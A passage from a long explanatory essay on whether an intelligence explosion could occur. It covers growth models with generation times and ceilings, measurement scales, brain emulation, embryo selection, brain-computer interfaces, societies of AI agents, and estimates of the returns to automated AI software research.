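A continuous equation represents only the overall rate of growth, so it does not separate larger improvements from shorter generation times. The difference matters when progress comes in separate steps. Singular growth then depends almost entirely on shortening the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, ever larger improvements make growth faster than exponential but never singular. That outcome was the exception in continuous models, but with separate steps it occurs whenever the gains grow fast enough and the generation time cannot shrink towards zero. Doubling time is no substitute for generation time, since in the six-month example the doubling time falls towards zero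 while the generation time stays the same.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Designing a better main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds, but the fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole. A system that kept redesigning its scaffolding around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

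If generation time falls a long way and then stops falling, an explosion would have distinct phases. Take a made-up case in which every loop improves capability by 20%:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research and a loop takes six months, so capability rises by 44% a year.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, and each loop takes 10% less time than the last. The yearly growth rate climbs. If this went on forever, infinitely many loops would fit into five years.
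3. **Machine-speed exponential.** Suppose that no loop can take less than two weeks. The process reaches that minimum after a little over four and a half years of acceleration, with capability nearly a hundred times higher. The growth rate then stops rising, but it stays at more than a hundredfold a year.
4. **Plateau.** Capability approaches some ceiling and growth dies away.

At the five-year mark, capability reaches infinity in the model without a minimum and about 500 times its starting level in the model with one. The two models agree closely for most of that period, so a singular equation may describe the second phase well and still be useless for predicting the third.

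The example assumes that every loop brings the same percentage gain, which is close to what Chalmers's proportionality thesis was meant to establish. The phases themselves give no reason to assume this. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, growth in the third phase would become linear, and if the gains shrank fast enough, there would be hardly any explosion.

The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The second term is negligible at first, but it grows faster than the first and stops all progress when A reaches K. Ord gives several possible ceilings, at very different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The energy of a single star, the best possible silicon chip, or the best possible neural network might set a lower ceiling. Training data could set one lower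 still, because much of what people know is never written down. Progress might also stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

An intelligence explosion that stopped at the limits of the system's training data could leave a machine with large gaps in its abilities, and one that began with a different system might stop somewhere else. People sometimes assume the machine would be perfectly rational or nearly all-knowing because they reason as though an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself.

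### What the choice of measure changes

Chess has a clear ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports research that put perfect play at an Elo rating of about 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500 and had been gaining about 50 points a year. It argues that Elo is the natural scale for chess, since chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI and the US chess federation divides players into evenly spaced classes of 200 points. This is a reasonable argument for chess, but it is less clear what the equivalent scale would be for research ability, which has no official rating system.

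In the previous post in the series, CITP drew a sceptical conclusion from the pattern that Thorstad later cited, in which chess ratings rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. It suggested that if designing machines is similar, the rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after a time T would then be about T log T, which grows barely faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion. But this conclusion, like the trend in chess, depends on the scale of measurement. Exponentiating the measure, without changing the machines, turns T log T into T^T, which grows faster than any exponential.

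Published measures of AI progress have the same problem. A 2026 essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares two popular graphs. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rises in a nearly straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, grows at least exponentially. The essay argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. If the time horizon were taken literally as a measure of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined.

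Whether growth is faster than exponential is therefore partly a matter of convention, but whether it has a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If A goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date, only less steeply. Ord calls two measures similar when either one growing without bound implies that the other does too, and if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other. In the doubly exponential case, taking the logarithm once gives an ordinary exponential and taking it again gives a straight line, and none of the three has a singularity.

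When two measures are not similar, a singularity can be real on one and absent on the other. Suppose that an AI system gets steadily more reliable and on some date stops making mistakes. Its success rate rises to 100% and stays there, but its mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering, goes to infinity on that date. The system has simply become perfect at a certain kind of task. Ord compares this singularity to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations had a singularity that physicists took decades to recognise as a product of their coordinates.

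The time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark perfectly, however long they were. That system could still be worse than people at learning on the job, and other systems might do far harder tasks with much less compute. Infinite efficiency would also have limits, because current training methods work best where a computer can check the answer, and unlimited compute might not help much elsewhere.

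### Judging the curve while it is still rising

Capability can grow at an ever-increasing rate and still be finite at every future date. This would happen if some good measure of capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month. Someone who saw the first three months and assumed the standard equation would wrongly conclude that p was above 1 and that a singularity was coming.

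Ord shows more generally that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. Any growth already observed took a finite time, so whether the integral for t* is finite depends entirely on what happens later. For example, two processes could both follow dA/dt = A² until capability had risen a thousandfold, after which one continued and the other settled into exponential growth. A process that had shown only diminishing returns could also turn singular later.

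Ord still treats an observed exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. It would also help to know whether the exponent is rising or falling and how much further generation times can drop, so he suggests that AI companies report how long their training cycles take. Near a threshold, even this information may not be enough, because small differences in the exponent lead to very different futures and measurements of AI capability are noisy.

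The result also undermines forecasting less than it may seem to. It concerns what happens in the limit, whereas an intelligence explosion only requires years of progress to fit into months. Recent growth is evidence about whether that will happen over a finite stretch of the curve, such as the next thousandfold gain, though it can't settle the question.

Growth could easily be drastic without a singularity. In the example with rising monthly rates, capability would be about 300 times higher after a year. Growth also need not accelerate for long to be drastic. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord expects many of the dangers to appear in that case too.

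How drastic the change would be also depends on what is growing. CITP points out that computing power rose about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life, because people had to find ways to turn it into things they valued, and that became harder over time. Solomonoff was considering growth in research itself, and imagined a scientific community a hundred times larger producing the equivalent of relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. Economists who set λ below 1, to allow for duplicated work, would expect less. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought that a large machine's output might instead rise by more than its size, because its parts could share ideas in far more detail than people can.

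## Brain emulation, enhanced humans and networks of minds

AI that automates its own research is only one proposed source of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
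- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, although the first three all depended on the same progress in hardware and could therefore fail together. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later added whole brain emulation. A route is its own feedback loop only if its products speed up the next round of the same route. Some routes might instead provide a single improvement in researchers, who then do their best work on ordinary AI. So not every route would necessarily lead to still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale, which Vinge expected of any greater-than-human intelligence.

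### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation means reproducing the workings of a particular brain on a computer. It appeals because its builders would need a good copy of a brain rather than a theory of intelligence. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing their causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

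The work has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
2. **Modelling.** The map shows the wiring but not how strongly each connection acts or when each cell fires. Researchers choose equations for the neurons and connections, then adjust them until the model reproduces activity recorded in living brains.
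3. **Running.** A computer calculates the activity of the whole network and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

A successful emulation of a good engineer would be no smarter than the engineer. But its owner could copy it as quickly as a file, while a human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. The owner could also run it at a hundred times human speed, so that it did a year's work in under four days. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the most important kind. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" His doubt applies less to an emulated engineer, who can already do engineering, but it still suggests that more time and more copies would not solve some problems that a better mind could.

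Robin Hanson has worked out the economics of emulated workers, most fully in *The Age of Em* (2016). Firms today can build more machines but not more workers. If a third of income goes to the owners of machines, a common textbook value, doubling the machines while keeping the same workers raises output by only about 26%. Once the workers are emulations, firms can double both, which doubles output. An economy that reinvests its output then grows exponentially even without new ideas. Its doubling time depends on how quickly it can reproduce its computers and factories, which Hanson estimates at about a month. Wages fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation, because firms keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than that.

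This would be an explosion in output, with a growth exponent p of about 1. It would become an intelligence explosion if enough of the emulations worked on improving emulations. They could design cheaper chips, find out which biological details the model can leave out, or try small changes on copies of themselves and keep the changes that help. Each success would make the next emulated researcher cheaper, faster or more capable. Emulation would therefore have its own feedback loop, much like the one in Solomonoff's equations but with copied people as the digital scientists.

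In late 2025, the technology was a long way from emulating a human brain. Complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

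The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although the best compression methods might reduce that by a factor of up to 128.

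Running the model is a smaller obstacle, but not a trivial one. A simplified mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest AI chips of 2025 held 288 gigabytes. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would fill at least 4,500 of those chips. At a dollar an hour per chip, an hour of work from one emulated person would cost thousands of dollars unless the emulation ran much faster than real time, which is difficult because the links between chips have limited speed. Hanson's economy could not start until that hour of work cost less than a human's hourly wage.

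Modelling is probably the hardest stage. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to catch every spike, and physical limits make this unlikely in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers will have to infer how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. Researchers also don't know whether a faithful copy must include hormones, glial cells or individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend first learning how structure relates to function in worms, flies and fish.

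AI is likely to come before emulation, though none of this shows that emulation is impossible. AI systems already do much of the research at AI companies, and AI tools account for a good part of the fall in the cost of tracing neurons. Emulation research could also contribute to AI instead of overtaking it. Bostrom suggested that an incomplete emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying any particular person.

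### Selecting embryos

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilization, in which doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports the main estimate from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos instead of one at random.

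A short formula shows where such numbers come from:

gain ≈ c × 15 × √(v/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. Only about half of that variation occurs between siblings, so v is divided by two. The factor c is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically scores above the average of its group. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

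Shulman and Bostrom's figure corresponds to a v of 50%, and no score has come near that. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that scores based on common variants could add at most 9 points when choosing the best of ten embryos, which corresponds to a v of about 33%. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025), the scores predicted about 12% of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. With that value, the formula gives a little under 6 points, assuming the score predicts as well between siblings as between strangers. A simulation in the newsletter post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also gave about 6 points. The post adds that one person's results typically differ by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

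Real patients would gain less, because the best embryo may not survive storage or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated a realistic gain of less than one IQ point with the scores available in 2016. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026), fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

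Larger gains would need repeated selection. In the scheme that Shulman and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would:

1. choose the embryos with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which mature in six months or less;
3. combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos;
4. repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with two centuries for ten 20-year human generations. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten for ten rounds would add less than 130 IQ points. A gain near that limit would go far beyond the range in which anyone has tested what IQ means. The method also depends on technology that does not exist for people. *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease* (2026) reports that researchers have made cells resembling early human eggs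 from stem cells, but not yet working eggs.

### A loop that takes twenty years

A participant in *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, rewrote Good's argument for this route. In this version, if improving people is an intellectual activity, an "ultraintelligent person" could produce still better people, who could do the same again. Like the original, it does not show that the gains would stay as large from one round to the next. The rewritten version also has a problem with time.

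Iterated selection shortens the wait between rounds of selection, but one round does not make the next any faster, because embryos cannot improve the method. Feedback begins only when the resulting children have grown up, trained and improved the method, which takes at least 20 years. *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* describes a similar scheme for livestock, where it would remove most of the delay because breeders do not need the animals to improve the method.

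If each generation were twice as good at this research as its parents, which is a generous assumption, ability would double every 20 years, or grow about 3.5% a year. Ten doublings would take two centuries. At the pace Forethought estimated, AI software efficiency doubles ten times in five years. Each human generation might achieve a larger improvement than the one before, but with 20 years between generations, the human loop could not fit years of progress into months.

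Hanson also objects that the easy gains in human intelligence should run out too. Single-round embryo selection is a good example. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post that is optimistic about genetic enhancement, gives gains of about 6 points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and only 11.5 from two hundred. Iterated selection delays the problem, because each round reshuffles the genes and creates new differences to select from. But selection can only combine variants that the original donors carried. Once it has collected the useful ones, further progress requires someone to work out which new genes would help, which is much harder than ranking embryos.

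Enhancement is therefore better seen as a source of researchers than as a path to an explosion. A generation of outstanding scientists could make a large difference to AI or brain emulation if those fields still lacked a breakthrough when the scientists grew up. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

### Connecting brains to computers

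Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Brain-computer interfaces are the most direct version of the idea. They can already help some people who are paralysed or deaf, but Bostrom doubted that they would make healthy people much more intelligent. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online guide to the book, quotes his reasons at length. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and the eye already sends nearly ten million bits per second to a part of the brain that evolved to interpret them. A faster connection would not help much unless the rest of the brain could also process more. Replacing enough of the brain to do that would amount to building an AI, which could work just as well outside the skull.

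The strongest reply in that discussion is that people take in information quickly but get it out slowly, through speech and typing, so an implant that read their intentions might save time. It would probably save more time in fast chess than in research, where the thinking usually takes longer than the typing. Either way, the brain itself stays the same, and each major upgrade might need another operation. An interface could make AI researchers somewhat better at their work, but it is hard to see how it would form a feedback loop of its own.

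### Societies of people and AI agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a more specific case for the networks on Vinge's list. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an article for the journal *Science*, they expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They argue that the idea of one mind improving itself without limit is almost certainly wrong.

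Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from language and institutions rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate, so that no one had to rediscover all of it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy the accounts served, but the system as a whole could manage it. Chollet had also placed most human ability outside the individual brain, but he saw this as a reason to doubt that there would be an explosion, whereas Evans and colleagues take it as a guide to where one will happen.

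They also cite experiments by Kim and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often read like a debate between several speakers who question and correct each other. When the experimenters strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. The pattern also became more common in models rewarded only for correct answers, although nobody had trained them to debate. This is good evidence that something like argument helps a model to reason, but weaker evidence about societies, since the whole debate takes place within a single model.

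The proposed mechanism is division of labour. An agent with a hard problem makes copies of itself, gives each copy a different part and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can assemble its own group, and the groups dissolve when the work is finished. Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions as into the agents, so that this can work with billions of agents. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and large groups of agents would need similar roles and rules.

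Here the organization around the machines improves, rather than the machine's design as in Good's argument, and people remain part of that organization. The article overstates this contrast, because Vinge had already guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would be a society of competent parts, and the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe depends on a growing population of AI researchers, not on one machine.

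Making copies and giving them subtasks is recursive, but it becomes recursive self-improvement only if the group keeps something that makes its next improvement easier. An agent that splits into a hundred copies for an hour and then merges them may finish the job sooner, but it starts the next job no more capable than before. The agents might instead write better rules for working together, which would help them find even better rules, or their results might be used to train a better model. In the second case, organization is only an input to ordinary AI research. One participant in *SRG 4* similarly remarked that most of the superintelligence in a team of people and AI would come from the AI.

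So only improvement in the organization itself would make this a separate loop, and how far it could go is unclear. Useful changes to the rules for groups of agents may run out as soon as Ord expects them to for scaffolding, and larger groups duplicate more work. But human institutions have supported several thousand years of progress with essentially the same brains, which suggests that organization can achieve a great deal before it reaches a limit.

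That progress was slow by the standards of an intelligence explosion. Evans and colleagues apply the term to transitions such as the rise of language, which took far longer than months, and they think the next explosion has already begun. They don't estimate how fast it is going or whether it is speeding up. Agents could try new institutions much faster than people can, perhaps thousands in a day, if a computer can judge which ones work. If people have to judge the results or agree to the new rules, each round will take as long as they need to decide.

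## Automated AI research that improves software

AI companies are already moving toward automating software research, and this route needs no new chips, surgery or institutions. Software here means everything in an AI system apart from the hardware, including the design of the neural network, the training method, the training data and the scaffolding around the finished model. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI took over all of this research while the amount of compute stayed fixed. They called explosive progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues examined newer evidence and concluded that such an explosion is possible.

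This loop can run quickly because a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model is ready, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction to put to use. AI research is also unusually easy to automate, because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success.

### How the loop runs

With research fully automated, one trip around the loop has four steps:

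1. **AI systems do the research.** They propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. **The research produces better software.** A new training method might reach the same performance with half the compute, for example.
3. **Better software makes AI cheaper or more capable.** OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the model cheaper to run, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 mostly made it more capable.
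4. **The effective workforce grows.** This is the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Cheaper AI means more copies on the same hardware, and more capable AI means that each copy gets more done.

The larger workforce then repeats the process from the first step. According to Chan and colleagues, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

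The loop begins to work before AI can do everything. By 2026 the best systems could finish AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, though GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. People have to do the tasks that AI cannot, and better software does not increase the number of human researchers, but they can concentrate on those tasks. In Forethought's example, if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

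### How large the workforce would be

Chan and colleagues estimate the automated workforce by dividing the text a company's AI systems can produce in a day by the text that a day of research takes. AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

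10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. If the number of tokens per researcher-day is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the workforce would be between 2 million and 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to about 80 million workers. The second used the 100,000 to a million tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate, which counted only work that AI could already do, was 7 million, with a 90% interval from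 400,000 to about 300 million.

All of these figures assume that a future AI researcher will cost about as much to run as today's systems, an assumption Chan and colleagues state explicitly. That assumption may well be wrong at first. Forethought points out that early systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about as many as the companies already employ. Running costs would keep falling, but if they halved every six months, removing a thousandfold disadvantage would take about five years.

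Present spending also suggests that converting tokens into researchers only makes sense once AI can do the whole job. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5's output, $600 buys 60 million tokens, or 120 researcher-days at 500,000 tokens each. This estimate is very rough, because prices have since changed and much of the money may go on reading rather than writing. Still, it is far more than the gains that AI companies' own staff report, which are around fourfold at most in the surveys that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

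### When a growing workforce outruns harder problems

A large workforce would make research faster, but it would not by itself make research keep accelerating. For that, each improvement in software has to add more to the workforce than it adds to the difficulty of the next improvement. Chan and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

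Here A is the quality of AI software and E is effective research labour. As in the opening section, λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

E depends on hiring while people do the research, and on A once research is fully automated. If A measures how efficiently a system of fixed ability runs, doubling A doubles E, because the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently a company can train a system, doubling A produces a more capable system rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in capability is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

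In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

This is the standard growth equation, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate of software is therefore cA^(λ−β), which rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. Dividing both sides of this inequality by β gives the condition r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

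The condition cannot hold forever, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches its computational and physical limits.

### Estimates from three fields of AI

Researchers can estimate r from historical data, before AI automates any research. When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that quality doubles r times for each doubling of effort. If quality doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every thirteen, r is about 1.4.

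In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast algorithms in each field had become more efficient, and research effort by the number of papers published each year. Chan and colleagues describe the measure of effort as the number of authors, which an earlier study of computer vision used. Ho and Whitfill then estimated λ and β from these data, starting from broad assumptions under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome.

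Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The highest is for language models, the field most relevant to an intelligence explosion, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both of which include values below 1. The data therefore favour acceleration but don't rule out progress slowing down.

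Results from other kinds of software are just as mixed. Forethought lists central estimates of 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimization), and 0.8 for computer chess. These programs have less in common with modern AI, but the data for chess are much better. Chess ratings give a full record of progress over time, while the estimates for the main AI fields rest on a single average growth rate.

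Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025 instead of by papers. The company's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. Research effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. Switching from one reasonable measure of effort to the other therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

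### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

To find out how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates from the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, 0.39, sets the pace:

- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
- A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.

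Recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the first doubling also takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Software is then about 500 times better than at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The equation reaches infinity about two months later, so the tenfold speed-up happens shortly before the point where the equation must fail.

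The outcome is very different if r is lower. In the table, β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling stays at 4.5 months. Only λ changes.

| r | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 24% shorter | About 17 months | Over 11 times higher |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | The same | About 3.4 years | Unchanged |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 23% longer | About 9 years | Nearly 7 times lower |

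All three values of r fall within or very near two of the three intervals that Ho and Whitfill estimated for AI. An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. However, Forethought suggests that people might keep progress near that value by adding restrictions when it seemed too fast and lifting them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

The figure of 17 months is less certain than the value of r behind it. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call this value unrealistic and explain that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β precisely on their own, although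 they hope that the ratio is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 32 months with a λ of 0.7.

On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace of progress, but the first fully automated workforce could be thousands of times larger than today's. Forethought guesses that the extra researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two before any further acceleration. If the first doubling takes one month, the tenfold increase in the example takes less than four months instead of 17, but it starts from a pace already several times faster than today's.

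Even if progress eventually fizzled out, it would be fast at first after such a jump. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the first four doublings would take less than six months, compared with eighteen months at the present pace. So the size of the initial workforce matters as well as r.

The equation can't be used to predict the initial jump. With λ at 1.40, it implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress nearly 16,000 times faster, and software would double about every twelve minutes. Economists developed the equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research people can do at the same time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries in sequence. They describe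 an alternative from the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers help less when software quality has not kept up with them. This avoids the absurdly fast doubling, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

### Why r is hard to measure

The most serious problem probably makes the estimates too high. During the years the data cover, companies were rapidly adding compute as well as researchers. Some of the progress that appears to come from researchers may have depended on larger computers, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that training algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales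 but only 1.5 times at small ones. Measured in doublings, progress at small scales was less than half as fast, so an r based on it would be less than half as large.

This may understate what researchers could do with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds. Forethought, by contrast, argues that fixed hardware would worsen diminishing returns, because each new scale of hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and those would run out. To allow for this, Forethought lowered its best guess for r to a range of about 0.5 to 2.

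Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort and compute for the rest, adding AI researchers without adding compute divides the effective r by three. Ho and Whitfill note that this would push all their central estimates below 1. The result depends on how well labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses two models whose results conflict on this question.

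Counts of papers and authors are a poor measure of research labour, so estimates of r based on them could be too high or too low. For example, language models use an important component, the residual connection, that came from computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the work that improved them. If the missing work grew more slowly than the work in the count, true effort doubled fewer times than the data suggest and the real r is higher, while faster growth would make it lower. Ho and Whitfill think that the estimate from OpenAI's figures is probably too low, because the figures leave out academic research, where staff and computing have grown more slowly. But they add that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful, since nobody knows whether they will work at the largest scales.

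It is also unclear whether measuring efficiency instead of capability makes estimates of r too high or too low. Existing estimates measure how efficiently companies can train a system, but the size of the workforce depends most directly on how efficiently they can run one, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, a more capable AI adds more to the workforce than the equation allows, and the estimated r is too low. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. Measuring progress by intelligence would then give fewer doublings for the same effort, and so a lower r.

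The estimates are clearly too low in one respect, because most of them cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They leave out gains from later training and from scaffolding that lets a model use tools. According to an analysis that Forethought cites, individual techniques of this kind often improve performance in a particular area as much as increasing training compute fivefold would.

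These errors do not obviously cancel out. The effect of growing compute is a strong reason to expect a lower r in a software explosion. The neglected gains after pre-training suggest a higher r, but nobody has measured how much research effort they required, so we can't yet be confident that they offset the effect of compute. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are therefore better evidence that acceleration is possible than that it is likely.

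### What acceleration would need before full automation

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that companies could answer earlier, which is whether better AI already adds enough to research for progress to accelerate with no increase in human labour or compute. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

- **The return to research**, or how much a 1% increase in research effort raises the efficiency of algorithms.
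- **The response of research to capability**, or how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves.
- **The response of capability to efficiency**, or how much better AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

In Chan and colleagues' model, full automation is a special case where doubling software quality doubles the workforce, so the last two quantities multiply to exactly 1 and only the return to research matters.

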